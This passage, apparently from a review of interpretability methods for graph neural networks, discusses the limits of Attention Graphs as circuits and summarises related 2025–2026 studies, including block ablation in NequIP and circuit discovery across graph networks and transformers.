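El and colleagues note that multiplying the tables ignores non-linear steps and that averaging may oversimplify what the heads do. The product also leaves out the step where each layer adds a node's old vector to the new information. An Attention Graph shows which nodes may influence each other on one input graph, but not what information passes between them or which neurons process it, so it is not a circuit in either Olah's or Conmy's sense.

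### Related searches in 2025 and 2026

*When Do Tensor Product Paths Matter?* (2026) examines NequIP, a graph network that predicts forces on atoms. It describes an experiment that switches off 174 internal blocks one at a time and measures the error in the predicted forces. The results rank the blocks by importance but don't show how they work together, and the method can miss two blocks that do the same job.

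*Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) also concerns molecules, but its models are transformers that take SMILES strings as input, not graph networks. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) do the reverse of MINAR and use graph networks to find circuits in transformers.
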